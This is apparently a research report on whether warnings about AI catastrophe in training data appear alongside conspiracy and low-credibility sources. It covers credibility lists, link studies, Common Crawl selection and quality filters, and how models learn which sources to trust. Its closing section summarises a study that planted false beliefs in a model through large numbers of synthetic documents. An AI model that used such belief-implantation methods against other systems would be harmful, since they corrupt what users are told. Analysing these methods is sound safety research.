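Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) warn against this mistake in *CRED-1*, which merges two open lists into one of 2,672 domains with credibility problems. They advise treating any domain not on the list as unknown. They also warn that most of the listed sites are in English, that the list inherits any errors in its sources, and that a site's credibility can change.

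How many of their domains count as fringe depends heavily on the definition. They class only 153 as conspiracy sites. Another 493 publish fabricated content, and 589 regularly fall short of journalistic standards. Half of the list, 1,335 domains, is "mixed", meaning that a site publishes some factual reporting alongside biased or misleading material. This report's definition of a fringe source would include the first three groups, 1,235 domains in all, and exclude the mixed sites. A researcher who included the mixed sites would be measuring closeness to a much milder kind of unreliability.

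Gaps in a list distort the fringe share more than the lift. Suppose a list misses half of the fringe documents in the invented corpus at random. The measured fringe share falls from 3% to 1.5% among documents on AI catastrophe and from 1% to 0.5% overall, but the lift is still 3. If the gaps are not random, the lift will be wrong too. For example, the lists concentrate on news sites, so they may miss personal blogs that specialize in stories about AI plots.

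One precaution is to repeat the analysis with a stricter list. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) merged lists from several organizations and experts and found that their coverage was uneven. As a check, it also used a "consensus" list of sites that at least three of the sources had named. If the lift of AI catastrophe text were similar with both lists, disagreements about individual sites would matter less.

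### What links between sites show

Hyperlinks provide another measure of closeness. A researcher counts how often sites link to other sites of the same kind.

Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, merged four public lists of misinformation sites. After removing duplicates and obvious mistakes, such as the satirical site The Onion, they had 1,059 domains. They matched these with 1,059 popular sites that they judged trustworthy, and in early 2021 they collected the links from every site that still worked. Of the links on the misinformation sites' home pages, 17.90% led to other misinformation sites. For the trustworthy sites, the figure was 0.62%. When the team included links from pages one click further on, the gap narrowed to 9.27% against 1.03%.

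Misinformation sites clearly cluster, but this comparison probably exaggerates how much. The trustworthy group included ESPN, Adobe and weather.com, which have little reason to link to political sites of any kind. A comparison with small, reliable political sites would be fairer.

Some of the mutual linking also comes from a single publisher. Sehgal and colleagues found a network of 102 sites with names such as climate.news and medicine.news, and traced all of them to a company created by the founder of Natural News. A researcher who counted these sites as independent sources would greatly overstate how many publishers had covered a story.

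Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2021), in *No Calm in The Storm*, mapped the sites devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory in which a cabal of Satanic pedophiles controls American politics and media. They started from two forums popular with believers and followed the links outward. To find more QAnon sites, they measured how far each candidate's connections overlapped with those of sites they had already confirmed. If $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of sites connected to two websites, the overlap is

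$$\frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}.$$

This measure equals 0 if the two websites share no connections and 1 if the less connected website shares all of its connections with the other. The team used it to narrow about 3,000 candidates to 600, then checked those by hand to reach a final list of 324 QAnon sites. Researchers could use the same measure to compare a website about AI risk with a conspiracy site.

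The team then examined links between QAnon sites and news sites. Of 189 misinformation sites, 40% linked to at least one QAnon site, compared with 22% of 167 "authentic" news sites, meaning those that generally follow journalistic norms. Misinformation sites linked to an average of 4.5 QAnon sites, and authentic sites to an average of 0.8. QAnon sites, in turn, linked to 89% of the misinformation sites and 88% of the authentic ones.

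In *A Golden Age* (2023), the same three researchers extended the work to 755 sites about five conspiracy theories: QAnon, COVID-19, UFOs, the September 11 attacks and the flat earth. They also examined whether different groups of sites linked to the same domains. QAnon sites linked to 4.8% of the domains that misinformation sites linked to, and to 1.5% of the domains that authentic news sites linked to. As in the invented example, the first share is about three times the second, but it is still small.

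The overlap looks much larger as a share of the domains that conspiracy sites linked to. For each of the five theories, authentic news sites also linked to at least 37.4% of those domains. Conspiracy sites use a lot of mainstream material but are mostly ignored by mainstream sites.

If writing about AI follows the same pattern, conspiracy sites will often cite newspaper reports about AI risk, but newspapers will seldom cite conspiracy sites. Most credible warnings in the training data would then appear with no fringe material nearby, which would make a credibility discount less likely.

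This is conjecture, because none of the three studies had a category for AI. They also analyzed whole domains rather than individual pages, so a newspaper's link to a conspiracy site could come from an article about an election. A better test would measure the share of links on individual pages about AI catastrophe that lead to fringe domains, and compare it with the share for other pages on the same sites. The result would still describe the web better than it described training, because plain-text training files omit the addresses behind links.

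### Estimating credibility across the whole web

Credibility lists cover very little of the web. Lin, Lasser and colleagues scored 11,520 domains. The smallest monthly network in CrediBench, a dataset that Kondrup and colleagues built from Common Crawl, has 45 million, about 4,000 times as many. A program that accurately predicted the credibility of unlisted domains could let researchers calculate lift for far more of a corpus.

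One component of the CrediBench programs turns a site's text into a list of numbers that represents its content. Another produces a list that represents the site's position in the network of links, using sites up to three links away. The last component combines the two lists and predicts a score. In one test, the mean error was 0.129 when the programs used sites up to three links away and 0.138 when they used only sites one link away, so a site's wider surroundings carry some information about its credibility.

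Averaging these numbers over three months cut the combined program's mean error from 0.111 to 0.107. Kondrup and colleagues compare this with an error of 0.162, but that is a weak benchmark. It comes from asking GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to rate a site from little more than its name, which is barely more accurate than giving every site the average score. The combined program's error is about a quarter lower than the 0.145 of the best earlier method they tested, which used only simple features of the links.

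With an average error of 0.107, the estimates can separate Infowars from The New York Times but can't reliably place sites on either side of a cut-off. The largest error was 0.515, enough to make a site with a score of 0.90 look worse than Fox News. A site misjudged by that much could distort the lift if it published a lot about AI.

The team also trained programs to sort sites into credible and not credible, and raised accuracy from 56% to 85%. This result has limited relevance to fringe sites, because about 650,000 of the roughly 662,000 labels come from collections of phishing sites, which imitate real businesses to steal passwords, and of legitimate sites for comparison. Phishing sites have little in common with conspiracy sites except that both are unreliable. Only 4,818 labels concern misinformation, and a program trained on those alone classified 47% of the full test set correctly,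 no better than guessing.

CrediBench has much of what a researcher would need to calculate lift, including page text and a way to estimate the credibility of unrated sites. The researcher would still have to find the pages about AI catastrophe.

### Errors that could change the answer

Finding those pages is difficult. For their training experiment, Tice and colleagues wrote a keyword filter to remove text about AI. Some terms, such as "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough to flag a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "dangerous". The team wanted the filter to catch all 230 examples they had labeled as showing AI systems or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the corpus. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

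That figure is far too high to be an estimate of how much text concerns AI catastrophe. The flagged documents included a report on a public discussion of military ethics, illustrated with a robot that looks for land mines, and a podcast excerpt that mostly advertised a free networking course. The team accepted such false matches because they wanted to miss as little as possible. False matches are a serious problem for measuring lift, however. Suppose a search of the invented corpus returns the 20,000 documents on AI catastrophe plus 20,000 about ordinary robots and software, and 1% of the added documents are on fringe sites. The fringe share falls to 800 in 40,000, or 2%, and the lift drops from 3 to 2.

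A narrow search can also mislead. A search for researchers' terms such as "misalignment" will find papers but miss fringe posts about machines enslaving humanity, which makes the lift too low. A search for "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, might make it too high. Researchers can correct the counts by having people read random samples of both the matched and the unmatched documents.

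Links made to refute or ridicule a site are another source of error. In the QAnon study, PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, linked to 13 QAnon sites, among the most of any authentic news site. Hanley and colleagues also found that QAnon sites often linked to newspapers to ridicule them as "fake news". Anyone who counted every link as an endorsement would wrongly conclude that fact-checkers promote QAnon and that QAnon believers trust the press.

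The same confusion can affect lift, because AI catastrophe discourse includes text that disputes the claim. For example, an article on a conspiracy site may mock the warnings as a ploy by technology companies. Such an article raises the lift, but it could lead a model to rate the warnings as more credible if the model has learned to treat these sites' claims as unreliable. Researchers should therefore record whether each document asserts, disputes or merely reports the claim, and calculate lift separately for each group.

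Copied articles further complicate the count, because low-quality sites often reproduce articles from better sources such as the Associated Press, as Lin, Lasser and colleagues note. Suppose 200 of the 600 fringe documents on AI catastrophe are agency reports. If the researcher stops counting them as fringe, the fringe share falls from 3% to 2%. The lift falls to about 2 if fringe sites rarely copy articles on other subjects. It stays at 3 if a third of all their documents are copies and the researcher reclassifies those too. Whether to reclassify them depends on the question. The copies are weak evidence of what fringe writers think of AI, but they still put a sober warning next to a fringe site's name.

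How close the two kinds of text appear also depends on when and how the web was crawled. Common Crawl lacked 309 of the 755 conspiracy sites in *A Golden Age*, mostly very small ones, so Hanley and colleagues had to crawl the web themselves too. Kondrup and colleagues analyzed three months of CrediBench networks and found that only 49% of domains and 19% of links appeared in every month. A program that used only links, trained on data from November, classified 74.3% of sites correctly that month but only 54.0% in December. With text added, accuracy fell only from 81.5% to 79.2%.

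Changes over several years can be less random. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out, though crawlers can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites restricted Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

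This trend could raise the lift even if nobody wrote anything new. Suppose reputable news sites supply 1 million documents in the invented corpus, including 10,000 of the 20,000 on AI catastrophe. If a later crawl is missing half of these news documents, including 5,000 of those on AI catastrophe, the fringe share of the documents on AI catastrophe rises from 3% to 4%. The fringe share of the whole corpus hardly changes, because most of the web is not news, so the lift rises from 3 to 3.8. A lift measured on one year's crawl may be wrong for a model trained on a different year's crawl.

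## What crawling and filtering leave in the training data

Developers turn a web crawl into a training corpus with a pipeline, a series of programs that discards most of the text. What remains may contain AI warnings and fringe content in quite different proportions from the web itself. Two invented pages can serve as examples. One is a post on a conspiracy site claiming that a hidden elite is building AI to reduce the world's population. The other is an essay on a research institute's site arguing that AI systems could escape human control. Researchers have measured parts of the process such pages go through, but nobody appears to have tracked fringe pages about AI from the crawl to the finished corpus.

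### What the crawler collects

Common Crawl has to choose. Its database listed 25 billion addresses in August 2023, according to Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, and its director said that a crawl stops at about three billion pages. Since 2017 the choice has depended mostly on harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone could reach a site by following links from other sites. For a site $v$, the score is

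$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(u,v)},$$

where $d(u,v)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $u$ to site $v$. A site that links directly to $v$ adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to $v$ adds nothing. The crawler is more likely to visit sites with high scores, and it takes more of their pages. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, confirms that Common Crawl still works this way and visits high-scoring sites more often.

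The research institute probably has the higher score, because mainstream sites seldom link to conspiracy sites. Conspiracy sites also can't raise each other's scores much unless outside sites link to them. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* notes that harmonic centrality is hard to manipulate with artificial links. For example, if the 102 sites connected to the founder of Natural News all linked to one another and no other site linked to any of them, the formula would give each a score of only 101, very little on a web of many millions of sites.

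A single link from a well-connected site can raise a site's score far more. If a newspaper with score $H$ links to a conspiracy site, any site that can reach the newspaper in $d$ steps can reach the conspiracy site in at most $d+1$. Since $d$ is at least 1, $1/(d+1)$ is at least half of $1/d$, so the conspiracy site's score is at least $H/2$. By the same reasoning, any site that it links to scores at least $H/3$, so one newspaper link can raise the scores of a whole group of conspiracy sites, even if the newspaper linked only to refute the first one. A site with half the newspaper's score could still rank much lower, since many sites may have scores in between. The essay's advantage at this step is therefore inferred from a documented rule, and its size is unknown.

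Common Crawl rarely collects PDFs, the format of most research papers. If the essay exists only as a PDF, the crawler will probably miss it, whereas the conspiracy post is almost certainly an ordinary web page. Baack notes that developers often add separate collections, such as the scientific papers on arXiv, which would make up for some of the missing PDFs.

Site owners' choices also favor fringe pages over news, because misinformation sites rarely bar Common Crawl's crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that, among reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, the share barring the crawler rose from 4.79% in September 2023 to 48.31% in May 2025. These figures measure permissions, not training data, and a developer can still use crawls from before the newspapers objected. The research institute may well not bar the crawler, but newspaper reports about its essay are now less likely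 to enter new crawls.

### Extraction, word filters and duplicates

After the crawl, a program extracts the text of each page, and developers filter it with simple rules. Most of the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English text. Both invented pages are in English, so they pass this rule, which removes both fringe and credible writing in other languages.

Baack describes another common rule, which keeps only lines that end with a punctuation mark in order to remove menus and other clutter. Headlines, bylines and site names rarely end with punctuation either, so the rule can delete the clearest clues to who published a page. Both pages would remain in the data, but they would be harder to tell apart.

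One popular list of obscenities contains 402 English terms. A filter that uses the list would keep a conspiracy post written without those terms but might remove an essay that discusses AI-generated pornography. No one has measured how this filtering affects pages about AI.

The effect of removing duplicates must also be inferred. If twenty conspiracy sites post the same article, the program may keep only one copy, so removing duplicates probably reduces fringe text that spreads by copying. But it also reduces copies of a news agency's report on the essay, and the remaining copy could come from a fringe site. Articles that retell a story in new words usually remain. Removing duplicates also weakens the benefit of frequent crawling, because repeated captures of an unchanged page count only once.

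C4, an early corpus from Google, shows what such rules can leave behind. Google made it by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot, and the Allen Institute for AI later re-created it (Storybench, *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*). The Washington Post (2023) used that copy to rank about 10 million of the corpus's 15 million sites by how many tokens each supplied, leaving out those it could not categorize. Half of the top ten were news outlets, with nytimes.com in 4th place. But RT.com, a Russian state-backed site, was 65th, Breitbart was 159th and vdare.com, an anti-immigration site, was 993rd. NewsGuard gave all three low trust ratings. The corpus also included sites that promoted QAnon and "pizzagate", the false claim that a Washington pizza restaurant was a front for pedophiles.

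Common Crawl's stated aim, according to the Post, is to favor sites that are both important and reputable, but the ranks suggest that it was better at finding important sites than reputable ones. The Post's top ten business and industrial sites include globalresearch.ca, a Canadian site that promotes conspiracy theories. The message board 4chan.org ranked only 4,339,889th, perhaps partly because many of its posts would fail the obscenity filter. If so, the filter left polished fringe writing in the data and removed only the crude kind.

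The Post's count shows that fringe sites got through filtering, but their combined share of the text cannot be calculated from their ranks. The snapshot also dates from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so it contains little of what people have written about AI catastrophe.

### What quality filters favor

Many developers also score each page for quality. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition in this field. In practice, it often means that a small trained program, called a classifier, judges the page to be similar to a reference collection. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 discarded about 98.7% of its data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021).

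*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt that classifier from OpenAI's description and tested whether it favored accurate news. The researchers trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages. They used it to score about 9,900 articles from news sources rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from sources rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that at any cut-off, the shares of the two groups that passed would differ by no more than about two percentage points.

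The classifier responded to subject and style instead. When the researchers scored opinion pieces from American school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with other features held constant. Doubling a piece's length raised the score by about 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by about 5. A long, impersonal conspiracy post about politics would probably score well, and the research essay might score no higher.

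Newer classifiers use different criteria. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them. FineWeb-Edu, trained on ratings from a large language model, estimates a page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext detects word pairs typical of a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers use both to build open corpora of trillions of tokens drawn entirely from Common Crawl.

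To see what each classifier favors, the team built WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and format. They started with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Simple rules and the removal of duplicates cut about 88% of these before any quality scoring, leaving 200 billion. A large language model then labeled a sample of pages with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The team trained a much smaller model on these labels and used it to label the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was confident, the small model's labels matched its labels 93.5% of the time for topic and 91.8% for format.

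The team then used each classifier to select the 30 billion tokens it scored highest. The table gives the percentage of tokens in some of the categories that matter most for writing about AI risk.

| Category | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
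| Format: other nonfiction, such as essays | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Format: news article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Format: personal blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Format: comment section or forum | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |

Since each classifier kept 15% of the text, these shares also show how likely each format was to be kept. FineWeb-Edu kept about 54% of academic writing, 11% of personal blogs and 8% of comment sections. DCLM-fasttext kept about 27%, 17% and 22%. If the essay counts as academic writing and the conspiracy post as a blog, FineWeb-Edu is about five times as likely to keep the essay as the post, but DCLM-fasttext is only 1.6 times as likely.

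These measurements cover whole categories, so applying them to the two pages is an inference. WebOrganizer has no category for conspiracy theories or for AI, and Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that its categories do not capture factual errors. Plenty of serious writing about AI risk appears on personal blogs, where it would share a format with many conspiracy posts. Both classifiers also reduced the share of news articles, so newspaper reports on AI warnings may have become rarer, along with fringe articles written in the style of news.

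A classifier may also score some pages higher than others within a category. To measure how much this matters, the team trained models on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as each classifier's selection. This reproduced 84% of FineWeb-Edu's improvement on standard tests, but only 35% of DCLM-fasttext's. The choice of individual pages therefore seems to matter more for DCLM-fasttext, and the table is a poorer guide to which pages that classifier keeps.

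Finally, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for two tests, one of academic knowledge and one of common sense. The predicted mixture raised science and technology from 4.1% to 25.5% of the text and academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9%, which would favor the research essay. But when the team chose a mixture for the common-sense test alone, science and technology fell to 2.3%. Raising a category's share also raises the share of every page in it, so if the tool labels a post about mind-reading robots as science and technology, that post gains as much as the essay does.

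The team published its corpus with the labels attached, so a researcher could replace most of the inferences above with measurements. They could match the sites in the corpus to a credibility list, pick out the pages about AI catastrophe, and count how many of them each classifier keeps.

### How much of the text concerns AI

The best available figures for AI-related text come from Tice and colleagues, whose keyword blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Discussion of AI catastrophe probably makes up a far smaller share.

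Of the 221 terms that count on their own, 151 are general terms such as "large language models", and the others are names of AI laboratories, safety organizations and fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The remaining terms count only in pairs, with one word from a set of 128 for intelligent machines and one from a set of 336 that includes "kills" and "extinction", but also "goals". The two words can be anywhere in the document, so a review that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner and a dangerous staircase would count.

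Most of the flagged documents contained such a pair. The most frequent keywords were ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers", which can also mean electrical equipment. One flagged article praised AI for diagnosing cancer, then listed six kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid, on the grounds that misapplied AI is "dangerous snake oil". The article criticized AI but was not about human extinction.

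Document length also inflates the figure, because a long document is more likely to contain a matching pair of words by accident. The 9.30% appears to be a share of tokens, since the filter reduced the unique pretraining text from 500 billion tokens to 453.5 billion. Long documents therefore count for more, and the share of documents flagged may be lower.

Even 9.30% may not be an upper limit. The blocklist caught all 230 of the team's labeled examples of conflict, but the team designed it to do so, and found most of its labeled documents by searching for science-fiction terms or drawing on collections of writing about AI safety. The blocklist could therefore miss a conspiracy post about "the Beast system" that never mentions AI or robots. Such posts are probably too rare to change the total much, but a study of fringe content needs them.

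Someone would have to read a random sample of the flagged documents to estimate from the figure how much of the pretraining data discusses catastrophe. If 2% of the flagged text concerned catastrophe, for example, the share in the pretraining data would be about 0.19%. Sorting the same sample by source would show how much of it came from fringe sites.

### What happens to links and addresses

If both invented pages reach the corpus, text extraction will already have removed the addresses behind their links, and with them most of the pages' visible connections to the rest of the web. When Wettig and colleagues used a language model to label their pages, they had to tell it that it could not see hyperlinks and would have to deduce them from the text.

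Common Crawl still publishes the links as a separate dataset, and the edition for February to April 2026 contains 4.8 billion links between 124.6 million domains. These links help determine which pages enter the crawl, so a dense cluster of conspiracy sites can influence what the crawler collects. But the links are not part of the text a model is trained on, so the model may not learn that the sites were connected.

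Developers also use each page's address, mainly for sorting and filtering. Some pipelines reject a page if its address contains a forbidden word, and others set aside sites such as Wikipedia so that developers can add them separately. WebOrganizer's labeling program uses the address along with the text. Without the address, its agreement with the large model fell only slightly, from 93.5% to 92.1% for topics and from 91.8% to 88.9% for formats.

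A language model's training text can include each page's web address, but this is not standard. Wettig and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which models performed better when their training text came with information about its source. Without this information, a model has to rely on clues in the text, such as the phrase "Infowars has learned", a full address pasted into a comment, or the kind of wording that Kondrup and colleagues' programs used to predict credibility.

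Developers usually shuffle documents, separating pages from the same site, and then pack them into fixed-length sequences, which is more efficient than training on each page separately. Wettig and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. A 500-word conspiracy post might share a sequence that long with a recipe and part of a car manual.

The model should learn almost nothing about AI from which documents are packed together in a training sequence. If fringe pages make up 1% of the documents in a shuffled corpus, the page packed next to a research essay on AI has about a 1% chance of being a fringe page, the same as the page next to a recipe, so the lift between packed neighbors is about 1. Some developers also prevent the model from using one document in a sequence to predict the next, which removes even accidental connections.

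Packing also cuts long pages into pieces. An essay of 6,000 words is about 8,000 tokens, which fills about four sequences of 2,048. The title, author and institution usually appear only in the first sequence. In the others, only the vocabulary and citations indicate where the argument came from. Tice and colleagues also pretrained with sequences of 2,048 tokens but raised the length to 16,384 for midtraining, which is long enough to hold the whole essay. Short conspiracy posts are more likely to stay in one piece, along with any names and slogans that identify their source.

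The strongest remaining connection between AI risk and conspiracy content is within a page, such as when a conspiracy theory appears in the comments below an article on AI risk. How often this connection remains in the data depends on whether the extraction program keeps the comments, and partly on the quality filter. DCLM-fasttext selected nearly three times as much text from comment sections and forums as FineWeb-Edu did. Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore train their models on very different amounts of the text most likely to contain both sober warnings and conspiracy theories.

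## How models learn and apply source credibility

A page's style and any site names in its text can hint at who published it, even when the corpus contains no web addresses. To discount claims from unreliable sources, a model would have to use these hints to judge claims as well as to predict words. It might learn less during training from text that looks unreliable, or it might give less weight to unreliable sources named in a prompt or returned by a web search. Researchers have found some evidence of both, but apparently nobody has tested either on warnings about AI. Most of their experiments also measure which of two conflicting sources a model favors, whereas fringe sites and newspapers often make the same claim about AI catastrophe.

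### When an unreliable report should lower belief

Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how much a report should change someone's belief in a claim. It uses odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim is true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim is false})}$$

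The fraction measures how much information the report carries. It is 3 if the source is three times as likely to make the report when the claim is true as when it is false, and 1 if the source is equally likely to make it either way.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone starts by giving AI catastrophe a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. A mainstream report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The person then reads a warning on a fringe site. Assume that the two sources are independent, so that neither copies the other or draws on the same informant. The final probability depends on what the fringe report does to the odds:

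| Effect of the fringe report | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Triples the odds | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Raises the odds by half | 4.5 to 9 | 33% |
| Carries no information | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Halves the odds | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |

Only the 14% result is a credibility discount, because there the fringe site's assertion counts as evidence against the claim. Someone who trusts the site, but less than the mainstream source, might end at 33%, and someone who considers the site worthless should ignore its assertion and stay at 25%.

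For a site's warning of a catastrophe to halve the odds that the warning is true, the site must be twice as likely to give it when it is false as when it is true. Few sites can meet that condition. A site that promotes whatever scientists reject might come close, but its reports then depend on scientists' views, so a reader who already knows those views learns nothing more from the site. Discounting a claim is more justified when only fringe sites make it, because the lack of coverage by reliable sources is evidence against it. That doesn't apply to AI catastrophe, which major newspapers and prominent researchers discuss openly.

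A language model doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule, so it could discount a claim through crude association even when the rule wouldn't justify it.

### Useful text and true text

During training, learning that a source is reliable benefits a model only if it helps the model predict other text. Suppose a conspiracy site reports that a politician is dead, while thousands of other pages describe her at work. Absorbing the site's claim would make the model worse at predicting those pages, so training pushes it to give the site less weight. If the other pages repeated the false report, training would push the model to give the site more weight.

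Claims about AI catastrophe are a harder case because they are forecasts, and no page in the corpus can show whether they came true. A model could learn to distrust fringe sites on this subject only from their record on other subjects or from pages that disagree with them.

Training also does not seem to filter out a claim just because it is false. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution a 50% probability.

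When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 59.0% for preferring the correct solution, where 50% means no preference. Smaller models trained on the same data showed no preference. When the errors all followed one false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to differences in length between the solutions. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast between random and rule-based errors. However, the score was 55.6% with one false rule of a different design, so it is unclear which falsehoods training can filter. Krestnikov concludes that training provides no inherent "truth compass" in these settings.

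A popular conspiracy theory is more like a consistent rule than a random error, because believers repeat the same story. Repetition also had a strong effect. When 60% of the math solutions followed the false rule, the model favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% did, it favored the false solution in 90% of them. Math problems are very different from arguments about the future of AI, but the results suggest that a model needs another clue, such as a source's track record, to give less weight to a coherent false story.

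### How a model can learn which sources are reliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn such a record and apply it to new statements. They used Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and data on 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A definition linked each string to a name and began with a tag, also a random string, that represented a source.

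In the first stage of further training, the model saw definitions along with separate questions and answers, such as "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". The definitions for 1,000 people had one tag and always matched the answers. The definitions for another 1,000 had a second tag and never matched the answers. The model could therefore learn that only the first tag was reliable. The tags had no meaning before this stage, so any difference in how the model treated them had to come from it.

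In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new people with the same two tags but no questions about them. The team then asked questions whose correct answers fit the new definitions. The model answered more accurately about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it had learned to do so in the first. This is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to absorb more from one source than from another.

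The evidence that models discount unreliable sources is weaker. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on people with false definitions than on people with no definition. The team concluded that it had partly absorbed the false definitions, probably because the string and the name appeared together. An ideal learner would have noticed that the unreliable tag was always wrong and treated each of its definitions as evidence against the name it gave. If a model can partly absorb claims from a source that is always wrong, a conspiracy site that is wrong only some of the time seems unlikely to lower the model's belief in everything the site asserts.

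One test asked the model directly whose name a string stood for. The model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen, worse on those with the reliable tag, and worst on those with the unreliable tag. The team could not explain this result. When they trained a model on the data from both stages together, it did best on definitions with the reliable tag. A model may therefore learn that one source is worse than another without giving the better source more weight than an unfamiliar one.

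The experiments also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fit the answers. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one. A sober warning about AI on a site with a bad record could similarly lose influence, but losing only some of it would not make a model discount AI risk.

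One possible explanation is that each training example changes the model's parameters in a particular direction, and some of these updates align. After the first stage, the update from a new definition was more closely aligned with the update from correct answers about that person when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also improved the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this difference in alignment but did not establish what caused it. They also suggest that the model may have learned to read the tags as something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". Only this second explanation predicts that a statement with the unreliable tag would make the model less likely to believe it, which fits poorly with the finding that the model partly absorbed false definitions.

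*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes results like these as a kind of inference, in which the model uses facts from earlier training to work out which sources are reliable. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size, so it could be stronger in today's much larger models. But the original experiments used only artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also warn that conspiracy theories could benefit from the effect, because theories that are common enough may appear to confirm one another. For example, the 102 sites linked to the founder of Natural News could make each other's claims look well supported.

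Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested clues that occur in real text, including style and spelling. They invented conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, wrote each version in a different style, and trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on both. The model then gave the newspaper-style version the higher probability in 60.7% of comparisons with social media style and 63.9% of comparisons with novel style. When the versions differed in spelling, it gave the correctly spelled one the higher probability in 59.5% of comparisons. Each figure would be 50% if the model had no preference, so the advantage is modest. In another family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspaper style over social media style.

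To find out where such preferences come from, the team attributed some biographies to invented newspapers and varied how often the rest of the data agreed with each one. The model came to favor the newspaper that agreed with the other data more often. If real training works this way, a source's learned reliability depends on how often it agrees with most of the training text. A conspiracy site's claims about vaccines would lower its learned reliability, but repeating a common warning about AI might partly restore it. If the site is also written in the style of a newspaper, the model has less basis for treating it differently from one.

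### When apparent credibility makes little difference

The experiments with tags and styles gave the model contradictory information, so learning to tell the sources apart was useful. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a case more like that of AI catastrophe, in which many documents support the same claim. They tested whether training could make a model believe false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, an assistant with 70 billion parameters, on the result.

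The trained models often used the false facts in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. To test how much the apparent sources mattered, the team revised the documents to include only real, well-known people and institutions in one version, fictional ones in another, and no names or signs of authority in a third. These changes had no strong effect on what the model came to believe. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain. Consistency among the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered more than the apparent source.

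Even explicit warnings often failed to stop the model from believing the documents. The team put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another version, they also listed the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in the most absurd claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When the team asked the model directly whether it could trust the documents, it easily recognized that they were false, so it could evidently judge a source's credibility without using that judgment to decide what to believe.

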